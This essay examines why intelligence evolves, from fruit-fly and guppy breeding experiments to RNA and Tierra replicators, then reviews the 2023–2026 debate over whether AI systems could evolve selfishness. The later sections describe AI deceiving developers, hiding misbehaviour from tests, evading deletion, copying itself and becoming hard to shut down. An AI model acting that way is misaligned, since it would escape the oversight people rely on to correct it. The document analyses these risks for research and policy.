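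Those years matter because the benefits of learning come late. In a 2003 paper on hunter-gatherers, the economist Arthur Robson and the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan treated the brain as a form of capital. The body invests in it early in life and benefits from the learned skills in adulthood. An animal that is likely to die young should not make that investment.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose an animal gives up food worth c a year for T years while it learns, and afterwards gains an extra g a year until it dies. If it dies at a constant rate m, its expected loss is c(1 − e^(−mT))/m and its expected gain is g·e^(−mT)/m. Learning pays only if

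g/c > e^(mT) − 1

If an apprenticeship lasts 15 years and the death rate is 2% a year, the yearly gain afterwards has to be only 0.35 times the yearly sacrifice during it to make up for the loss. At a death rate of 10% it has to be 3.5 times the sacrifice, and at 30% about 89 times. The same human-style childhood could therefore be worthwhile for a species with a low death rate and hopeless for one with a high death rate, even if both learned equally well. Robson and Kaplan argued that the timing of productivity also affects lifespan. An animal whose most productive years come late gains more from staying alive, so selection should favour longer lives along with larger brains.

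Human brains use a lot of energy, yet humans use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size. In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler reasoned that some other organ must have shrunk to compensate. Their expensive-tissue hypothesis proposes that it was the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is much smaller in humans than in a typical primate of the same weight. Richer food would have made a small gut sufficient.

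If brains and guts compete for energy, species with larger brains for their size should have smaller guts. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested this in 2011 on 100 species of mammals, 23 of them primates. When they left body fat out of the comparison, larger-brained species did not have smaller guts, or smaller versions of any other energy-hungry organ. They did tend to carry less fat. Stored fat can protect an animal from starvation, and so can a larger brain, by helping it find food.

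*Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019) cites comparisons among frogs and among the cichlid fishes of Lake Tanganyika in which, unlike in mammals, big brains do go with small guts. Having a smaller gut is apparently one of several ways to meet a bigger brain's energy needs. A species can also eat more, move less, grow more slowly or have fewer young. The failed test in mammals therefore counts against a particular account of how human ancestors met those needs, but it doesn't suggest that their bigger brains involved no trade-off.

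### Flies that evolved to learn faster

Breeding experiments can isolate the effects of a brain, which comparisons between species can't do because a monkey and a shrew, for example, differ in many other ways. Tadeusz Kawecki, an evolutionary biologist who ran several such experiments at the University of Fribourg, asked The New York Times, "If it's so great to be smart, why have most animals remained dumb?"

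*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why animals haven't evolved better learning. There may be no selection for it, animals may lack the inherited variation that selection needs, or the disadvantages of better learning may outweigh its benefits. A breeder can test whether the variation exists by selecting for better learning and checking whether it improves over generations.

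Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected flies for learning over 51 generations. They offered flies orange and pineapple jelly, one of them spiked with bitter quinine. After three hours they gave the flies fresh, unspiked jelly of both flavours and bred only from eggs laid on the flavour that had been harmless. In the next generation they spiked the other flavour, so an inborn dislike of orange would have been useless in the long run, and only flies that remembered their own experience did consistently well. According to The New York Times, the flies had clearly improved after 15 generations. They learned the difference in less than an hour, while their ancestors had taken many hours.

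Flies could thus easily evolve better learning, but wild flies hadn't. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) looked for the reason by making larvae compete for food. When yeast was scarce, about half of the larvae from the fast-learning lines survived competition with another strain, compared with 80% of ordinary larvae. To make up for this, each surviving fast learner would have to leave 60% more offspring than an ordinary fly.

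Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that adult flies from populations selected for learning were also worse off. They lived 15% shorter lives on average than unselected flies and laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. Some expected disadvantages did not appear. The selected flies developed at the normal speed, resisted drying out as well as unselected flies, and were no less likely to survive from egg to adult when they weren't competing for scarce food.

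Harmful genes can also become common in a breeding population by chance, and might have shortened the flies' lives without any connection to learning. Replicate populations make that less likely, but the better evidence comes from experiments that tested learning in flies that had evolved under other pressures. Burger and colleagues tested flies from lines selected for long life and found that they learned almost 40% worse when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies that evolved on poor food for 30 generations also became worse learners. Nobody selected those flies for or against learning, but it declined as surviving on poor food became more important.

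Biologists distinguish the cost of being able to learn, which an animal incurs even if it never learns anything, from the cost of learning itself. Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, measured the second cost by training flies to connect a smell with a shock. Flies that rested between lessons formed long-term memories, which require the brain to make new proteins. Fagan (2005) reports that, without food or water, these flies died about four hours, or 19%, sooner than controls. Flies given the same lessons without rests formed a less stable memory that requires no new protein, and they survived as long as the controls.

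Starving flies stop forming the kind of memory that takes the most energy. Plaçais and Preat, in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, restored it by artificially activating two pairs of neurons during training. The flies remembered the lesson, but their survival fell by about a third, according to National Geographic's *Starving flies must shut down memories or die*. Watrobska (2026) cites such trade-offs, including reduced egg-laying, as evidence that long-term memory requires a lot of energy. A well-fed fly may be able to meet much of this demand by eating more.

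### Why a high cost can go with a high return

The experiments measured what happens when learning goes beyond the level at which wild flies had settled. At that level, the benefit of a little more learning should roughly equal the harm it does. If a little more does a lot of harm, then the last bit of learning the flies kept must have helped them a lot, so the experiments don't show that learning is of little use to a fly.

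The square-root model of brain size illustrates this. With A = 1 and c = 0.1, the best brain size is 25, which adds 5 units of fitness and subtracts 2.5. One more unit of brain would add 0.099 and subtract 0.1. An experimenter who enlarged the brain would correctly find that this lowered fitness, even though an animal with a brain of size 25 is 2.5 units fitter than one with no brain. Kawecki similarly thinks of wild animal populations as being at a balance between the costs and benefits of learning.

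The fly experiments support Mayr's suspicion that greater intelligence often brings no net benefit. But they count against the idea that intelligence is rare because it is hard to evolve, at least for small improvements, since the flies evolved those in months.

The cost also varies from species to species. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) trained *Nasonia*, tiny wasps that lay their eggs in fly pupae, to associate a colour with a host, and bred from the quickest learners. Over ten generations, the wasps' rate of choosing the right colour rose from about 62% to about 67%, without any change in brain size. The researchers found no clear reduction in lifespan or number of offspring.

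The estimate for the wasps was imprecise, however. The selected wasps died at 1.22 times the rate of the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.69. If the death rate is constant, the flies' 15% shorter lifespan corresponds to a rate about 1.18 times as high. The wasps' lives could therefore have been shortened as much as the flies' without the experiment detecting it.

In a more informative test, Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting for learning in some lines and waited 22 generations. If the genes behind fast learning had lowered fitness by 10%, the ratio of fast-learning to ordinary variants should have fallen ninefold in that time. If they had lowered it by 1%, the ratio should have fallen by only a fifth. Learning declined slowly, so they inferred that the genes lowered fitness only slightly. But a line that has already lost its ordinary variants can't return to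 them, however much the fast-learning genes lower fitness. And even a 1% disadvantage would be large by the standards of natural selection if it lasted for thousands of generations in the wild.

### Guppies with bigger brains

Whereas the fly and wasp breeders selected for behaviour, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for brain size in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*. Because a guppy's brain can be weighed only by dissection, the team let pairs breed before killing them. They then compared the parents' brain weight with their body length and raised the young of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains for their length. They kept three lines for large brains and three for small ones. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%, with no difference in body size.

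The large-brained females did better in a numerical learning test. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, much as Aiello and Wheeler would have predicted, and produced about a fifth fewer young. Later studies found further benefits and costs. Large-brained males were better at learning their way to a female, according to *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*. Kotrschal (2015) reports that large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The large-brained lines also had a weaker innate immune response, the body's general defence against infection.

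In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether the larger brains helped the fish survive. They put 800 guppies, half of them large-brained, in each of six artificial streams. Brain size made no difference to survival in the first six weeks, when there were no predators. They then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. There was no real difference among males, with 38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained ones alive. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may see them more easily, which could have cancelled any benefit of a better brain. Bright colours also help males attract mates, but the experiment didn't measure this.

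In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal and colleagues kept guppies in separate tanks, safe from predators and with almost as much food as they could eat, until they died. The large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, 18% less than the small-brained fish, which lived 1,274. This does not necessarily contradict Robson and Kaplan, who expected large brains and long lives to evolve together. Longer life could evolve only if long-lived guppies left more young, and the breeders selected only for brain size. Across species, larger-brained animals generally do live longer.

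Which effect matters more depends on what kills guppies. If the risk of death in the streams was constant, a small-brained female could expect to live about 16 weeks with the predator and a large-brained one about 19. Fewer than one in a thousand of either kind would live to 1,044 days, so a shorter natural lifespan would hardly matter. Living a fifth longer would make up for breeding about 17% more slowly, which is close to the fertility difference found in the first experiment. On these rough figures, a larger brain helped a female guppy survive about long enough to offset her lower fertility, but only if there was a pike cichlid in her stream.

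The figures come from different generations under laboratory conditions, and they leave out slower growth and weaker immunity. Aiello welcomed the guppy work but said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending its findings to other animals. She wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

### What a slightly larger brain can do

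The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe also questioned whether the guppy results showed that larger brains meant better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Later tests on the same guppy lines have mostly supported their interpretation, but have also shown that the improvement is narrow.

Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, gave 96 female fish a choice between a red disc and a yellow one. Food lay under both discs, so the fish could not choose by smell, but they could push only one colour aside. After 30 trials the experimenters switched which colour could be moved, and they made ten such switches. A fish can relearn the answer after every switch, or it can learn the general rule that when one colour stops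 working, it should try the other. A fish that has learned the rule makes fewer mistakes with each switch.

By then the lines differed by about 15% in relative brain size and 12% in number of neurons. The large-brained females relearned faster after each switch but made more mistakes on the first trial, apparently because they remembered the old answer better. Neither group found the rule. Both got worse as the switches went on, and by the end the small-brained fish were right 63% of the time and the large-brained fish 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

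The larger brain didn't improve the guppies' ability to apply what they had learned to new situations, which general intelligence depends on. Boussard and colleagues conclude that differences in brain size of this magnitude aren't enough to produce the differences in strategy seen between species. The result doesn't show that general intelligence is useless to a guppy, because the larger-brained guppies had no more of it than the others. It is also hard to extrapolate the disadvantages of a larger brain from guppies to humans. The gap between chimpanzee and human brains is far larger than the gap between the guppy lines, and nobody knows whether the disadvantages of a small change in a fish scale up to a change like that.

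Newer guppy lines differ in the size of the telencephalon, the front part of the brain. Five generations of selection produced a difference of about 10%, and the behavioural results so far are mixed. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* found that males with larger telencephalons did better in a test of self-control. It found no difference between the groups of females it tested, but they came from an early generation in which telencephalon size didn't yet differ. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no effect on how shoals move. In 2025, *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals* reported that shoals with larger telencephalons reached decisions sooner when a predator threatened them, so a benefit again appeared under predation.

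### When learning is worth having

Organisms can cope with change without learning. The biologist Reuven Dukas points out that a bacterium, which has no nervous system, can swim away from a poison or switch on the genes for digesting a new food. Learning is an advantage only if it works better than inherited responses like these, and that depends on how the world changes as well as how much.

Suppose an inherited rule gives the right answer a fraction f of the time, and a learner relying on its own experience is right a fraction r of the time. If a right answer is worth b and learning costs k per decision, learning pays when

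(r − f)b > k

An inherited rule can be nearly perfect in a world that never changes, so the learner's accuracy, r, can't exceed the rule's accuracy, f, by much. If the rule is right 90% of the time and the learner 80%, learning is a disadvantage even if it takes no extra energy or time. When conditions change from hour to hour, past experience is a poor guide, and r falls to the level of guessing. Learning is worthwhile when conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay steady long enough for an animal to use what it has learned.

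Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens tested this idea in 2009 by letting fruit flies evolve for 30 generations under different patterns of change. They independently varied how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best choice was from one generation to the next. Some patterns favoured learning, while others selected against it. Mery and Kawecki's flies had lived under a pattern that suited learning almost perfectly, since the bad flavour alternated between generations but stayed the same within each fly's life.

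The same reasoning may explain differences between bee species. A species that feeds on one kind of flower can find it by inherited cues, while one that visits many kinds, each with its own shape and season, has more to gain from learning. In a 2008 study of bumblebees, which visit many kinds of flowers, the fastest-learning colonies collected up to 40% more nectar than slower ones. A bee that feeds on one kind of flower might get none of that benefit, so a single figure for the value of intelligence across all animals would mean very little.

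### Large-brained species in the wild

If learning is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, large-brained species should do well in new places. Daniel Sol and colleagues call this the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a large brain protects an animal against surprises by letting it invent new behaviour. In reviewing the evidence for their predation trial, Kotrschal and colleagues list several findings that support it. Larger-brained birds survive better in the wild and are more likely to colonise cities. When people release mammals, birds or reptiles outside their native range, the larger-brained species are more likely to establish themselves, though the same comparison in fishes showed no advantage.

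This is the best evidence against the view that large brains seldom give a net advantage, because it covers many species and measures survival outside the laboratory. But the evidence is only correlational, and large-brained animals differ from small-brained ones in other ways. They tend to live longer and have fewer young at a time, which affects a population's chances of survival regardless of its members' intelligence.

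Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues tried to separate these effects in a 2016 study of extinction risk in 474 mammal species. They used path analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through others. Brain size affected extinction risk only indirectly, because species with larger brains for their size have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters, all of which were associated with a higher risk of extinction.

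The two sets of findings are compatible. A clever species may find food in a strange city and still reproduce too slowly to replace the animals that die when people hunt them or clear their forest, because intelligence doesn't shorten pregnancy. Many of the dangers mammals now face arose long after their brains evolved, so the extinction results are weak evidence about whether those brains were a net advantage when they evolved. The results do fit the arithmetic of slow learning, however. If an animal spends 15 years learning, an increase in its yearly death rate from 2% to 10% means that learning must provide about ten times as much benefit to be worthwhile.

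## The case that simple replicators beat complex agents

A bigger brain often slows its owner's reproduction. If only the speed of copying mattered, selection should remove brains and everything else that takes time to build. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) tested this idea with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a strand of RNA. They combined this RNA in a test tube with the raw material for new strands and with replicase, the enzyme that copies it, to see what would happen if selection favored only the fastest copying.

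After 20 minutes the researchers moved a drop of the mixture into a fresh tube, where it made up about a twelfth of the volume, and let the copying start again. They made 74 such transfers, gradually shortening the time between them to five minutes. Strands that the enzyme finished copying early left the most copies in each drop.

In nature the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase, but in the test tube those genes only took up copying time. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses, and by the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast, and because each strand was only 17% as long as the original, the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast (2.6/0.17).

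A much smaller advantage would have been enough for the short strands to take over. Suppose a short strand doubles twice in the time a long one doubles once. In each such period the short strands multiply by four and the long ones by two, so the ratio of short to long doubles. If the short form starts as one in a million, the two forms are equally common after n periods, where

2^n = 1,000,000, so n ≈ 20

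After another 20 periods the long form is down to about one in a million.

The RNA could lose only so much. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the final strand had shed its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the strands did not really copy themselves, because the enzyme did the copying. The experimenters kept supplying this enzyme, which the shortened RNA could no longer help to make. Although the shortened RNA was the fastest copier in the experiment, it would have left no copies outside the tube, where the slower original could still infect a bacterium.

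### Parasites in a computer

Simple replicators can also live off complex ones without an experimenter's help. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built for programs to evolve in. Programs competed for processor time, which represented energy, and for room in a memory of 60,000 instructions, which represented living space. Ray wrote a single ancestor, an 80-instruction program that measured its own length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there. The system flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents. Whenever the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone.

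One flipped bit could turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring lacked the copying routine but used a neighbour's, since programs in Tierra could run each other's code. These parasites had fewer instructions to copy than their hosts, so they spread. When hosts became scarce, many parasites found no copying routine within reach, the reaper deleted them, and the hosts recovered.

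Later programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, until a 51-instruction parasite got around their defence. Some full-length programs then evolved to take over a parasite's processor and make it copy them instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions later replaced these full-length programs. The new programs could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and 27-instruction cheats invaded them. Nobody had written any of these strategies, and none of the programs could learn or plan. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* notes that other digital ecosystems have produced similar interactions, so they probably aren't quirks of Ray's design.

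Shorter programs did not always win in Tierra. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* says that rapid copying was the only selective pressure and that it led to shorter and shorter programs, but Ray could change how the system shared out processor time. Short programs had the advantage when every program got the same amount. When a program's share was proportional to its length, long programs could copy themselves as quickly as short ones. In long runs under that rule, programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps and then, within another million or two, were replaced by programs of 400 to 800. When Ray favoured long programs outright, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

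### How much a sloppy copier can keep

Long replicators have another difficulty, which the chemist Manfred Eigen analysed in 1971. The longer a strand is, the more likely a copy is to contain a mistake. Let u be the chance of an error at each letter and L the number of letters. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL). If the best strand makes σ copies for every copy that an average rival makes, it can hold its place only if it still makes more than one perfect copy in that time:

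σ·e^(−uL) > 1, so L < ln(σ)/u

Biologists call this limit the error threshold. Beyond it, errors spoil the best design faster than selection can restore it, and the population loses the design even though nothing better has appeared. A strand that copies twice as fast as its rivals, with an error rate of 1% per letter, can be at most 69 letters long. Copying ten times as fast as its rivals would raise the limit only to 230, while cutting the error rate to 0.1% would raise it from 69 to 693.

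A sloppy copier therefore has to stay simple, however fast it is. To grow longer, it needs machinery that corrects mistakes, and the instructions for that machinery take up letters too. Animal and plant cells have such machinery and make at most about one error per ten billion letters copied, according to a figure the philosophers Boudry and Friederich cite in *The Selfish Machine?*. With the same twofold advantage, that error rate would allow about seven billion letters, more than twice the length of the human genome.

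Two of Ray's communities may have died because they crossed something like this threshold. Both died shortly after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suggested that the programs had "melted". His system usually introduced one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions. At one error per 1,000, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly 92% of the time, a 400-instruction program 67% and a 1,400-instruction program only 25%.

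A slow program can outcompete a faster one, even of the same length, if mutations ruin fewer of its copies. Suppose the fast program makes ten copies in the time the slow one makes six, but mutations ruin 70% of the fast program's copies and only 30% of the slow one's. On average, the fast program leaves three working copies and the slow one leaves 4.2. Researchers observed this effect, called "survival of the flattest", in Avida, a later system for evolving programs, and then studied it in viruses that infect bacteria, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*.

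Avida also rewards complexity directly, by giving programs extra processor time for carrying out logical operations on numbers. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes earning this time as the main way that programs come to copy themselves faster. A program twice as long that earns three times as much processor time copies itself 1.5 times as fast. So complexity wins when it adds resources or protection faster than it adds copying work. A brain has to meet the same condition, which RNA strands in Spiegelman's test tube could not meet because a strand could get more enzyme than its rivals only by being quicker to copy.

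### Germs against people

Infectious disease is the hardest case to judge because it pits very simple replicators against the most intelligent species. A microbe that divides once an hour goes through about 219,000 generations in one human generation of 25 years. Microbes can evolve resistance to a drug while the patients' genes hardly change.

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and a thousand of them happen to resist a drug that kills 99.9% of the rest. After one course of treatment, about a million ordinary bacteria and a thousand resistant ones remain. If both kinds regrow at the same rate, they are equally common after a second course, and the resistant ones outnumber the others a thousand to one after a third. This kind of selection works even on RNA with no cell around it. When Spiegelman's group added a chemical that hinders copying, their RNA became more resistant within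 25 transfers by changing three letters.

Smallpox is a counterexample. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that it is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated after centuries of effort, which is true if we count only human diseases. The virus did not evolve a way to escape eradication. It had no animal host to survive in, its rash made cases easy to find, and the vaccine protected people for years. Vaccinators could contain each outbreak by immunizing the people around it, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. People eradicated the disease without any genetic change, by learning how to stop it and passing that knowledge on.

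Neither side has clearly won. Most human pathogens are still around, and the human population has grown about fivefold since 1900. Both have done well at leaving copies, partly because pathogens need living hosts. Boudry notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and Tierra's parasites died back when their hosts ran short. The contest shows that intelligence doesn't make a species generally immune to things that can't think, but also that learning lets a species respond in a way that doesn't depend on how fast it breeds.

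### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will act on AI systems too, because they meet Lewontin's three conditions. They don't have to copy themselves to do so. AI systems differ from one another, and new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some also spread more than others, because companies adopt and imitate the ones that work best.

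Hendrycks expects the result to be selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. Organisms can behave this way without understanding what they are doing. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both, and the cuckoo leaves its eggs for other birds to raise.

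Hendrycks imagines one company requiring its AI system never to break the law, while a rival requires its system only to avoid getting caught. The second system has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is part of a firm's daily operations is harder to switch off than one that isn't, so it is more likely to stay in use. Hendrycks thinks careful developers can't prevent this by themselves, because less careful ones will outcompete them.

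Whether the rule-breaking system does better depends on its surroundings, as the best program length did in Tierra. Breaking a rule helps the system only if the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Where courts and customers reliably punish misconduct, the same competition favours the law-abiding system. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and cooperation could weaken the pressure, but he thinks competition has already led developers to trade away safety properties, such as rules that people can inspect, for performance.

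### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They distinguish two ways AI systems might evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control which systems get copied, much as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and whatever is best at getting copied becomes common without anyone choosing it. They argue that cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear in such an environment, even among very simple replicators. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem, though a confined one. Ray ran it on a simulated computer partly because programs evolving on a real one might have been hard to eradicate.

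An AI system could therefore be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals although it has no brain. On this view, the danger depends on whether a system can copy itself with inherited variation. The statement adds that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient enough replicator would eventually divert something that people need to survive.

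Müller and his colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for evasion, just as an incomplete course of antibiotics selects for resistance. If a company deletes 99.9% of the unauthorised copies of a program, the remaining copies are disproportionately those that are good at hiding. They conclude that human control over the copying of AI must be centralised and complete. AI could also evolve faster than animals do, because AI systems can pass on what they have learned and can improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated lineages. A language model might similarly work out what it needs to spread, and then find code that does it.

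### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument conflates two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's minimal conditions just as evolution in the wild does, yet it has made many breeds meek and obedient, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. We should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Hendrycks shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but then predicts the traits that blind selection produces.

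Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and feral once it has regained that control. They regard current AI as domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They don't claim that domestication makes AI safe, since breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems for killing. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

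An AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because only a system that was already selfish would have such aims to hide. Their answer works against deliberate scheming, but not against deception that evolves without intent, as the cuckoo's did. Suppose developers' tests catch 99% of the systems that misbehave openly, but only half of those that misbehave in situations the tests don't cover. Out of 100 of each, one open offender and 50 hidden ones would get through, though none had planned to. Well-behaved systems would still pass every time, however, so hidden misbehaviour would become more common overall only if it also made a system more useful or more profitable. Boudry and Friederich say that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect developers to miss such a build-up over many generations.

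### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry argued against *Evolvable AI* in a blog essay, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and in a short commentary that PNAS published in July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought his opponents had overstated how close it was. PNAS published their reply alongside the commentary.

Boudry and Müller's group disagree about what counts as a breeder. Müller and his colleagues had argued that when anyone can download and modify a model, thousands of users and companies shape what spreads, so the process resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked that way. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and most dog breeds. If some people select AI systems for addictiveness or for attacking computers, he says, the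 harm comes from those people's aims and not from blind evolution. He is right about the source of the harm, but many separate breeders can't withdraw a bad model as one company can, so his reply doesn't solve the problem of control.

Another dispute is about selecting for intelligence. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which did not affect who was in charge. Müller and his colleagues expect developers to select AI for cognitive ability, which has allowed humans to control other species. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about systems that can write software and use the internet.

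*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeding worked even though breeders sometimes learned that a dog was bad-tempered only when it bit someone, but the comparison is less reassuring where a single failure could be a catastrophe.

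Müller and his colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They argue that a system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which it could use to obtain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations. Boudry thinks language models only appear deceptive, because they continue stories the way human writers would. A moth with false eyes on its wings belongs to a lineage that spread because the trick worked, whereas a released model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. But Hendrycks points out that people reward a model in training for answers they believe are true, so where they are mistaken, training favours telling them what they expect to hear. This feedback loop rewards misleading people, though it acts on the model's weights and not on a population of competing models.

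AI agents have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues accept that this isn't a result of evolution, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. Evolution needs inherited variation as well as copying. Ordinary computer viruses copy themselves but hardly evolve because, as Ray explained in 1991, almost any random change to normal machine code breaks the program. He had to invent a language for Tierra that tolerated such changes better. Broken code is less of an obstacle for an agent that can rewrite its own code and check that it still works.

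*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and his colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that scientists had known the routes by which new diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have limited those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped them all in advance. The biology of the virus supports Boudry's objection, but the objection concerns how dangerous a newly escaped system would be, not whether to prevent the escape.

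The underlying disagreement is about how cautious to be. Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that caution can also harm people, and blames resistance to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. They are closer in practice, since Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

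In a letter in the same journal, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) tried to make the distinction usable. They propose that regulators ask whether a system can "become a lineage" by checking whether it can copy itself, whether changes to its memory, tools or code persist in those copies, how new variants arise, what makes some of them spread, and what the system can reach outside its own environment. These checks are more useful than arguing over whether a market resembles a farm or a jungle, because an AI could meet some of the conditions while people still controlled the others.

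If AI did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between hackers and antivirus companies, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. He would expect humans to lose permanently only if a rogue system improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, so his comparison with parasites that spare their hosts holds only for as long as feral programs need people to supply electricity and working computers.

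### Simple, or merely unplanned

None of these authors shows that simple things generally beat intelligent ones. The danger Hendrycks describes comes largely from AI systems becoming more intelligent than people. He compares humanity's position with that of gorillas and tigers, which are stronger than humans but now depend on them for survival. The more complex competitors also won in his example of evolution outside biology, in which early web browsers that displayed static pages lost to browsers such as Chrome, which could play video and run extensions.

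Müller and his colleagues give a closer example, the rabies virus, but rabies has not replaced the mammals it infects. They too expect selection to make AI more capable, and much of their worry is about what more capable systems could do. Intelligence has sometimes won completely in direct competition. Boudry mentions the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction towards the end of the last ice age.

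RNA and 45-instruction programs show that selection can produce effective and harmful strategies in things that have no intelligence, without any intelligent being directing it. This evidence doesn't show whether a mind is worth having, because neither the RNA nor the programs could have benefited from one.

Software also changes how simple and complex replicators compete. Every human child has to grow a brain and spend years learning, whereas a copy of a trained AI model has the original's abilities as soon as it runs. This removes much of the delay that makes intelligence a handicap for fast breeders, but running an intelligent program still takes computing power. If a simpler program needs a tenth as much, ten copies of it fit on the machines that run one copy of the more intelligent program, which has to obtain ten times as much computing power per copy to keep up.

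## Whether our own existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence was easy to evolve. Only planets where it evolved have anyone to consider the question, so even if that happened on just one planet in a trillion trillion, the people there would still find that it had evolved in their own history.

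In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, Earth would probably not have any, because people could have evolved on a planet without bats. Its presence here is therefore evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because any creature that wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve must already have it. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved.

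We may not be able to tell from our existence alone which of two scenarios described by Shulman and Bostrom is true. In Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 does, so we would almost certainly be the only human-level intelligence in the observable universe, which has something like 10^24 stars.

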